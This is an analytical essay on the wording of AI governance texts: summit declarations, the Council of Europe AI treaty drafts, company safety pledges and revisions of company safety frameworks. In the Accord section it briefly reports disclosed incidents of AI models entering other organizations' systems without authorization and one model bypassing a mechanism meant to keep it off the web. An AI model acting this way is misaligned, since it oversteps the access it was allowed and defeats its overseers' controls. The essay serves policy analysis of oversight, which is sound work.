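At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies also signed safety commitments, governments made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusion. The leaders of ten countries and the EU supported the creation of AI safety institutes and promised to "strive" to promote cooperation between them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU set a more specific aim, to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

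The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with no such thresholds. "Safe" appeared in a list of desirable qualities, between "ethical" and "secure". The signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. They used a stronger verb, "will", to promise further work on risks to information integrity, which are different from the catastrophic harm described in the Bletchley text.

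About sixty countries and organizations, including China and India, signed the statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The closest the United States came to an explanation was Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain apparently wanted more substance and the United States wanted less regulation, so no single change of wording would obviously have satisfied both.

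Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a nonbinding agreement built around inclusive, human-centric development and endorsed by 88 countries and international organizations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The participants started from the belief that AI's promise is best realized when humanity shares the benefits. They organized the declaration around seven pillars (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026), and the one closest to safety covers secure and trusted systems. Safety, which had been the reason for holding the Bletchley summit, was one of several subjects in New Delhi, alongside economic growth, science and access to AI resources.

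### Drafting the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The chair of its AI committee began the drafting with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document that Statewatch made public in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The chair revised it in January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated July, followed the committee's first reading. The final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), differs from the Zero Draft and the Consolidated Working Draft on the three provisions below.

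| Provision | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | States "undertake to apply" the treaty to public and private actors alike | The treaty "shall apply" to AI systems that could interfere with rights, whoever runs them | States "shall apply" the treaty to public bodies and their contractors, and "shall address risks and impacts" from other private actors |
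| Moratoria and bans | Certain practices "shall be banned", and states must "provide for the possibility" of banning others | States must "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | States must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" |
| National security | A ground for restricting some procedural rights; only national defense is outside the treaty | A ground for restricting one chapter of principles | States "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting national security; defense is also outside |

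No government had promised to follow the stronger versions. The zero draft was the chair's proposal, and the working draft marks all three provisions with an asterisk to show that the committee had not yet discussed their wording. The table therefore compares what the chair thought states might accept with what they did accept, whereas a company that rewrites its policy changes one already in force.

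### The duty regarding private companies

Suppose software for sorting job applications penalizes women. Under the zero draft, a state would have had to ensure that the software respected equality, no matter who used it. Under the final treaty, the article on equality applies in full when the user is a public employment office or a private firm acting on its behalf. When an ordinary employer uses the software, the state has to "address" the risk, either by extending the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

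According to the explanatory report, addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, but a state doesn't have to pass a law. "Voluntary measures" can be enough. For example, the state could point to an industry code that an employer had joined. The state must declare which method it has chosen, and it may amend the declaration at any time.

The draft treaty that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December, after a second reading, still contained three rival clauses on scope. The first applied the treaty to everybody. The second applied it to public authorities and had states take "appropriate steps" regarding private entities. The third had states address private-sector risks "progressively", a word that would let a government postpone almost anything. The final text's duty regarding companies is weaker than the one in the chair's drafts, but because it omits "progressively", it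 is firmer than some negotiators had been prepared to accept.

### From banning to assessing the need for a ban

The zero draft had two articles on banning AI. One listed practices that "shall be banned", including the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify or categorize people or infer their emotions, and some forms of social scoring that determine access to essential services. The other covered systems that posed an unacceptable risk, but it only required states to make a ban legally possible and to consider a ban if nothing else would reduce the risk.

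The list disappeared first. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair prepared before the committee's first reading of that text, omits it. This was the largest loss in the drafting, because the list had specified in advance which practices were forbidden. Under the list, a state whose police used emotion recognition would have been in breach, regardless of what its officials thought of the practice.

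The July 2023 draft required "mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban, which an outsider could check by looking for a law that let an authority stop a harmful use. But the draft also introduced "other appropriate measures" as an alternative, so a state might have complied with a mechanism for something milder.

The final Article 16(4) requires each state to "assess the need" for such measures, but only for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report leaves that judgment to each state. A state that finds no use incompatible never has to make the assessment. If it does find one, it must consider a ban but can decide against it without breaching Article 16(4).

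### National security

The chair's drafts from 2022 and 2023 both treated national security as a reason for limiting particular provisions. Under the 2022 zero draft, states could restrict people's rights to information about AI decisions and to human review of them, but only by law and where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". The July 2023 draft allowed exceptions to its chapter of principles where existing law permitted them. The long list of permitted grounds included national security, public safety and economic interests. That draft's chapters on remedies and risk management had no such clause.

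The final treaty does not require states to apply it to national security activities. It covers police who scan faces at a railway station to catch pickpockets, but a state does not have to apply it when an intelligence service uses the same cameras to find foreign agents. Under the explanatory report, regular law enforcement stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake, but in practice the government will largely decide when national security is at stake.

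One option in the December 2023 text would have exempted activities to protect "essential" national security interests "if" states conducted them consistently with international law. The final text omits "essential", covers activities "related to" protecting those interests, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The last change matters most because, under "if", a state that carried out unlawful surveillance would have lost the exemption, and the treaty's duties would have applied. An "understanding" that states will obey the law is much harder to read as a condition. The surveillance would still violate any human rights treaties the state had joined.

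The defense exemption was less of a concession. The organization's founding statute has always excluded national defense from its work, and the drafters copied that wording.

### What follows "shall"

This treaty's drafters mostly kept the word "shall" and changed what came after it, whereas the Paris climate negotiators fought over "shall" itself. The zero draft's provision that each party "shall take the necessary measures in its domestic legislation" became "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" in the final text.

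All the differences favor a state that wants to do little. "Or maintain" allows it to rely on laws it already has. "Appropriate" replaces "necessary", and "administrative or other" removes the need for legislation. According to the explanatory report, existing measures may be "equally sufficient", and states may also use guidance, circulars and other measures that are not legally binding. A country could become bound by the treaty, decide that its old laws on discrimination and data protection are adequate, and change nothing. That would be reasonable if those laws really were adequate, but a country with inadequate laws could rely on the same wording.

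The article on safety changed in the same way:

- In June 2022, states had to "ensure" that "adequate safety, security" and other technical requirements were in place.
- In July 2023, they had to "take appropriate measures to ensure" this.
- In the final text, they "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security.

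A country with no safety requirements for AI would have breached the 2022 wording. Under the final wording, a government that sponsored a conference on reliable AI could argue that it had complied. The word "safety" no longer appears in the article or its title, which is now "Reliability". Reliable software is not necessarily safe, since software that helps people make a poison can be entirely reliable.

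Dozens of other deletions changed the tone of the text but removed no duties. The drafts referred to "human rights and fundamental freedoms", while the final text refers mostly to "human rights", but according to a footnote in the explanatory report, the shorter phrase also covers fundamental freedoms. The drafters also replaced "design, development, use and decommissioning" with "activities within the lifecycle", which they meant to cover every stage from planning to retirement.

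A few edits made the treaty stricter. States must now require testing, "where appropriate", when developers significantly modify a system as well as before its first use. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have an effective possibility of complaining to the authorities. Each state must also report on its implementation within two years of joining, which neither the zero draft nor the working draft required. Another edit made the treaty less strict by replacing the zero draft's "right to human review" of decisions by AI with a right to "effective procedural guarantees". The explanatory report gives human review as an example of these guarantees, but the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

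### Did looser wording bring in more states?

The explanatory report justifies the treaty's "margin of flexibility" by citing the diversity of the parties' legal systems. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Argentina. When the treaty opened for signature, the Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called it "a strong and balanced text" with "a potentially global reach", Irish Tech News reported. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

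The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly welcomed the draft treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, an advocacy group that follows AI policy.

The signatures give the defense some support. By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They were the European Union, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU (all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey), and five of the eleven states from outside the Council that helped negotiate the treaty (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay).

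The treaty can bind only those that ratify it. The European Union did so on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), but no one else had by late October. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. The zero draft required six, including four from members. More than two years after the first signatures, the treaty had not met even the lower requirement, and none of the non-European states that the flexible wording was meant to attract had ratified it.

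The declarations on private companies are also a problem for the defense. Only three signatories had filed one. Norway and the EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, which is roughly what the zero draft would have required. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The others can wait until they ratify, so we don't yet know how many needed the looser option. The stricter choice required little extra of the EU, because it intends to carry out the obligation through its existing AI Act.

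This evidence does not show how governments would have responded to a stricter treaty. The United States might have walked out and taken others with it, or the same European states might have signed a treaty with a list of banned practices. The summit declarations suggest that wording only partly explains which governments sign. The Paris statement was milder on safety than the Bletchley Declaration and had no more legal force, yet two governments that had signed at Bletchley declined to sign it, and one of them complained that it was too vague.

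The better argument for a loose first treaty is that states can tighten it later, as they did with the ozone treaties. The Council of Europe's negotiators left room for this. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and under the explanatory report, states that choose the looser option for companies are expected to develop their approach over time. However, a conference of the treaty's parties would consider any additions, and it cannot begin that work until enough states have ratified the treaty.

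## Pledges that companies signed with governments, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also sought safety promises from AI companies directly. The three main pledges are the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. None of them is legally binding.

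Seven companies initially made the 2023 commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more had joined by July 2024. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and a few others, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed later. The Accord's six corporate signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. All six had already accepted the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had accepted the 2023 ones.

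| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | "commit to", with weaker verbs such as "work toward" | "will" and "commit not to" | "should", then "are committed to" |
| Who acts | The company, drawing on outside experts | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | The company's staff, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Trigger | A major public release of a model beyond the industry frontier | Risks that the company cannot keep below its own thresholds | None, since the controls run throughout training and deployment |
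| Consequence | Test the model and publish a report | Do not develop or deploy the model | Fix the problem |
| Deadline | None | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Enforcer | None | None | None outside the company |

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that its filters don't reliably prevent this. Under the 2023 commitments, the company must report the model's capabilities and limitations but may still release it. Under the Seoul commitments, it must hold the model back if the danger exceeds the company's own threshold and the company can't reduce that danger. Under the Accord, its staff and directors must make sure someone fixes the problem, but the text doesn't require them to do so before release.

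### The 2023 White House commitments

The eight commitments of 2023 differ in strength. The companies "commit to" red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it could do. They promise only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and to "prioritize" research on problems such as bias. A company could satisfy either promise by doing very little.

In the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The scope clause lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models then at that frontier. "Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time each new model is released. On the first reading, the red-teaming commitment has applied to almost every major model since. On the second, it applies only to a model that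 is more powerful than all its rivals at release, so a company whose models never lead would never have to red-team them. The first reading fits the list of models better, but the clause doesn't rule out the second.

The companies promised to look for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and to publish reports on significant new releases, but they did not promise to act on a bad test result, even for a model within scope.

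The passage on duration uses an even weaker verb. The companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. "Intend" is on the second rung of the obligation ladder and states only a plan, so a company that dropped its red-teaming promise before such regulations arrived would not have broken its word on how long the promise would last.

### The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments

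The Seoul companies signed their pledge six months after the Bletchley summit. According to Fortune (2024), critics had called Bletchley "worthy but toothless" because it produced so few near-term commitments, and a group of participants had called for "enforceable regulatory mandates" over voluntary measures in an open letter. The Seoul commitments were still voluntary, but they included a deadline and a consequence.

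Each company "will" assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it plans to keep risks below those thresholds. The companies had to publish all this in safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep its risks below the thresholds.

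This is the strictest sentence in the three pledges. Its verb is in the strongest category, and it covers development as well as release, so a company that trains a dangerous model breaks the pledge even if it uses the model only in-house.

Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Governments and other outsiders have a say only "as appropriate". The pledge's condition is also narrow, because it applies only when mitigations *cannot* keep the risk down. A company whose safeguards have failed might argue that better ones are a few months away. The preceding sentence of the pledge partly closes this gap by requiring a process under which the company continues only if, in its own judgment, the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

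Under the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve", but a company that changes its approach will publicly explain the change and its reasons. A company that changed its safety framework without saying so could therefore break the pledge, even if the new framework was reasonable. The same provision may weaken the promise to stop, which appears in one of the paragraphs it covers, because a company could argue that it may drop the promise as long as it explains why. But the provision lets companies change how they meet the commitments, and abandoning a commitment is not a way of meeting it. The text supports this stricter reading somewhat better, though no outside body has the authority to choose between the two.

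### "Should" and "are committed to" in the Accord

President Donald Trump posted the Accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on social media after meeting technology executives at the White House. Its better-known name can mislead because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and does not refer to a future system that surpasses people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

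The text is about a page long, plus signatures. It describes four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
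- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the system, receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

Journalists differed in how firmly they described the accord as binding the companies. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish the four layers. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, called the layers recommendations and best practices. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, used "must" and "mandates" for the same provisions.

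The text partly supports both versions. After setting out the four layers, the signatories say they consider these controls and audits critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

The two sentences have different subjects, which mostly resolves the conflict. "Should" applies to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, including those that did not sign. The signatories cannot bind competitors such as Mistral or China's DeepSeek, so they could only make a recommendation. "Are committed" applies to the six signatories. The later sentence governs them, because it would add nothing if it just repeated the recommendation. It also covers Nvidia, which is better known for making chips than for training frontier models.

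The six companies have promised to set up all four layers, though their wording leaves some room for doubt. "We are committed to doing this" is less clearly a promise than "we commit to doing this", because it can describe an attitude, as when a shop is committed to good service. But the companies named particular controls and audits and added that they would carry them out regardless of the law, which is hard to read as only goodwill. At the press briefing afterward, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described the text as containing "principles and commitments", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies did not promise to set up the layers by any particular date, so one with no board committee a year later could still maintain that it was working on it.

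### Whether the Accord requires anyone to halt a release

The Accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. It sets no threshold, and a company whose auditor reports a serious failure must fix it but may keep selling the model in the meantime. The internal team must ensure that problems get fixed, but the Accord does not give it a veto over a launch.

One passage comes closer to a ban. In the wording reproduced by Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, companies implement controls "to ensure" that none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Grammatically, "to ensure" gives the purpose of the controls, so a company whose model broke into someone else's network would not automatically have violated the Accord, although the break-in would be good evidence that its controls were not "robust". If the wording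 instead required companies to achieve the result, a company that could not guarantee its model's behavior would have to switch the model off. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) softened the passage further, reporting that the companies "would work to ensure" this result.

The passage responded to incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. According to Deutscher, the model behind OpenAI's best-known case, a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

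The auditors' task is also narrow. They assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to catch 60% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can approve it without asking whether 60% is enough. A good auditor might ask anyway, but the wording doesn't require it.

The Accord also has no provision on publishing the auditors' reports. The companies expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go to the board. The earlier pledges were stricter about disclosure. The 2023 commitments required public reports on significant new models, and the Seoul companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

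The Accord requires more independent oversight than the 2023 or Seoul commitments. In 2023 the companies agreed to draw on outside experts for red-teaming, and in Seoul they agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The Accord requires every signatory to have an external auditor or evaluator and a committee of independent directors. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. A board committee of the kind the Accord describes could let such concerns reach directors without going through the executives who had dismissed them.

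All six signatories remain under the Seoul promise to stop unless they withdraw it, and its omission from the Accord, a later text with different parties, is not a withdrawal. But a company that preferred the Accord's weaker standard could present it as the current one, particularly to an American audience.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". "Morally binding" is the more accurate description, because a constitution normally creates institutions that can enforce it, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored its promise would deserve blame but face no penalty under the Accord itself. Trump signed the document too, though none of its four layers gives the government anything to do.

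Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, which could include falsely claiming to have an independent auditor. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An overseer would give the companies someone to answer to, but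 the Accord creates no duty to report to the government, so a federal overseer would need some other authority, or the companies' cooperation, to see an auditor's findings.

Dario Amodei and David Sacks hold opposite views on AI policy, but the Accord's text supports both of their descriptions of it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower development, signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done.

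Sacks's phrase matches the document's opening, in which the signatories state that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. As with human responsibility for weapons, "responsible" means little unless someone can require the company to explain itself after something goes wrong. Amodei's phrase depends on a sentence near the end, which says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. "May" is on the third rung, and a signatory could lobby against every such law without breaking the Accord.

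All three pledges raise the problem of who can demand an answer from the company. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judges the leading labs' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Rost included them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. The comparison uses a test of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what the company does, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The Accord's board committee could meet all three conditions inside the company, since directors can dismiss a chief executive, but it gives the public none of these powers.

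### Whether companies kept the 2023 and 2024 pledges

The most detailed check of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The seven original signatories averaged about 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Some of the later group mainly build products on other companies' models, so it is less clear what commitments about models require of them.

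Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen received zero. Yet this commitment is one of the more precisely worded. It includes limiting access to employees whose jobs require it and setting up a program to detect insider threats. The commitment to "prioritize research on societal risks" is much vaguer, but a company can produce evidence for it by publishing a few papers.

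These results do not show whether companies kept precise promises more or less often than vague ones, because a score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might have good reasons to reveal little about it, and the commitment on weights required companies to have safeguards, not to disclose them. A commitment can specify exactly what a company must do and still give outsiders no way to check whether it has done so. Wang and colleagues ask for more specific commitments, and they therefore also recommend that companies disclose how they meet them in a form that others can verify.

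A promise to disclose can leave room for argument if it has no deadline. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short report that included safety information, about three weeks later. The company considered the March version an "experimental" release. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text required companies to publish a report on the day of release or specified whether an experimental version open to the public counts as a release.

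The Seoul deadline left much less room for dispute, because anyone could check whether a company had published a safety framework by the Paris summit. Several had not. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frameworks that researchers could assess, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories without one. The deadline also did not guarantee a finished document. On 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, xAI posted a draft that covered only unspecified future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and published one in August.

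Ten out of sixteen is slightly higher than the average score of 53% on the White House commitments, but the first figure is a count of documents and the second is a grade for conduct across eight subjects. The signatories also only partly overlap. A fair test of whether precision helps would compare precise and vague promises by the same companies on equally visible matters, but neither pledge contains enough such promises.

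Publishing a framework was also the easier part of the Seoul pledge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These criteria demand more than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge. But the researchers also found that nearly all the frameworks did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development, so an outsider cannot tell when the promise to stop applies.

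## How company safety frameworks were reworded, 2023 to 2026

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may change its safety framework but has to explain the change publicly. By July 2026, seven of the twelve developers with frameworks had issued at least two labeled versions, so anyone can compare the wordings and check them against each company's explanation.

Zhu reprints many of the old and new passages, along with any changelog, announcement or other account the company published of the revision. In the table below, "yes" means a reader of the company's account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. "Partly" means the account pointed to the commitment, or to the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change.

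| Company and revision | Earlier wording | Later wording | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | "commit to pause the scaling" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk" | No |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | Partly |
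| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety case "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Partly at most |
| Microsoft, 1 to the February 2026 version | "Every six months" | "At least every twelve months" | Partly |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" | Risks must be "acceptable", with "a margin of security" | No |

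### Did Anthropic's promise to pause disappear in 2024?

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, treats this as a promise to pause both development and deployment. Read literally, "and/or" let Anthropic choose, so it could have delayed a release and kept training. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* likewise argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause.

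In Version 2.0, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, one level above those the company then used, and it could not put them in place immediately. Compared with the 2023 sentence, this appears to drop the pause altogether.

It had not. The same section of version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), explains what acting promptly involves:

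- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are faster or simpler to set up.
- If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights.
- Anthropic will not train a model at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place. If a model in training reaches that level first, "we will pause training".

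The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not mention adding a training pause, so the new pause presumably dates from version 2.0. That version therefore narrowed the earlier pause rather than removing it. The new pause depends only on security against theft. According to a footnote, Anthropic may continue training once it meets the security standard, even if its safeguards against misuse still fall short.

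Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic has secured the model's weights but users keep getting past its filters. GovAI reads the 2023 policy as requiring the company to stop developing more capable models until it fixes the filters. Under version 2.2, it must restrict or withdraw the current model but may train a stronger one. If instead the filters work but the weights are poorly secured, the newer text is arguably firmer, because its wording, "will pause training", doesn't offer delay as an alternative.

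The 2.0 changelog mentioned none of this. It described a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Yet it openly listed other reductions. The interval between full assessments had gone from three months to six, and general requirements had replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer in testing. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the training pause as well.

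### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. In the eight weeks before the release, it had made two edits to its safety framework that affected what this step required.

The later edit came in version 2.2, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security must protect model weights from most attackers, including employees. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes every "sophisticated insider", which a footnote defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer whose job provides this access therefore counts as "sophisticated", even if copying the weights takes no special skill. Anthropic no longer has to be highly protected against that engineer, only against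 employees without such access and outside attackers the standard still covers.

Anthropic announced the change in its changelog and gave reasons. It thought an amateur weapon-maker was more likely to get help by tricking a public model than from a stolen copy, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That is plausible for amateurs, but the standard still covers criminal hacking groups, which can break in by taking over an employee's account. The text leaves unclear whether such an attack counts as outside crime or as an insider's access. Outsiders also could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, or whether Anthropic's security would have met the previous standard.

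The other edit removed Anthropic's 2023 promise about the next safety level, which was to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had broken this promise without publicly flagging its removal. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The article later added that the change was discussed in a redline, a copy marking every deletion and insertion.

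The changelog resolves part of the dispute, because it shows that Anthropic announced the change. In the entry for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define evaluations for the next level in advance. This was only seven weeks before the release to which the commitment would have applied. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in levels, and it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

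Anthropic also told Obsolete that its policy defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. This is correct, but the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching those capabilities. In version 2.2, Anthropic promises only to give more information about the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update. It could therefore release an ASL-3 model before working out these safeguards, although it still had to specify them before training or deploying a model that needed them.

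### What OpenAI's second version left to its discretion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if it scored "medium" risk or lower when tested with its safeguards on. Under version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The requirement is still mandatory, but it now depends on a judgment about what is sufficient instead of a score. OpenAI gave a good reason for this in the change log. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a capability test even if a determined user can get past the refusals. The new approach examines each safeguard directly and may be the better test, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a release broke the rule.

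The clause on outside access changed more. In the beta, OpenAI promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Under version 2, it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The clause still says "will", but OpenAI can avoid the duty by deciding that deeper testing is unnecessary. Version 2 also drops the promise of government access. None of the twelve items in the change log covers the changes to this clause.

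The log also omits a footnote under which models adapted from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger TheZvi warned readers at the time not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

OpenAI did announce that it would no longer track persuasion under the framework. The beta had classed a model as "high" risk, which would have barred its release, if it could persuade people as effectively as "a country-wide change agent". Under version 2, no level of persuasive ability triggers a test or a safeguard. OpenAI said it would instead address the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, covers "harmful manipulation" in version 3.0 of its framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

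### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival has released, or is about to release, a comparable system without similar safeguards. OpenAI added one in version 2 of its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one in a footnote in version 2.2, and version 3.4 (2026) devotes an appendix to commitments related to competitors. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company, when deciding whether to deploy a model, consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu found no such provision in version 2.0.

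The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses differ in what the company must do first:

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
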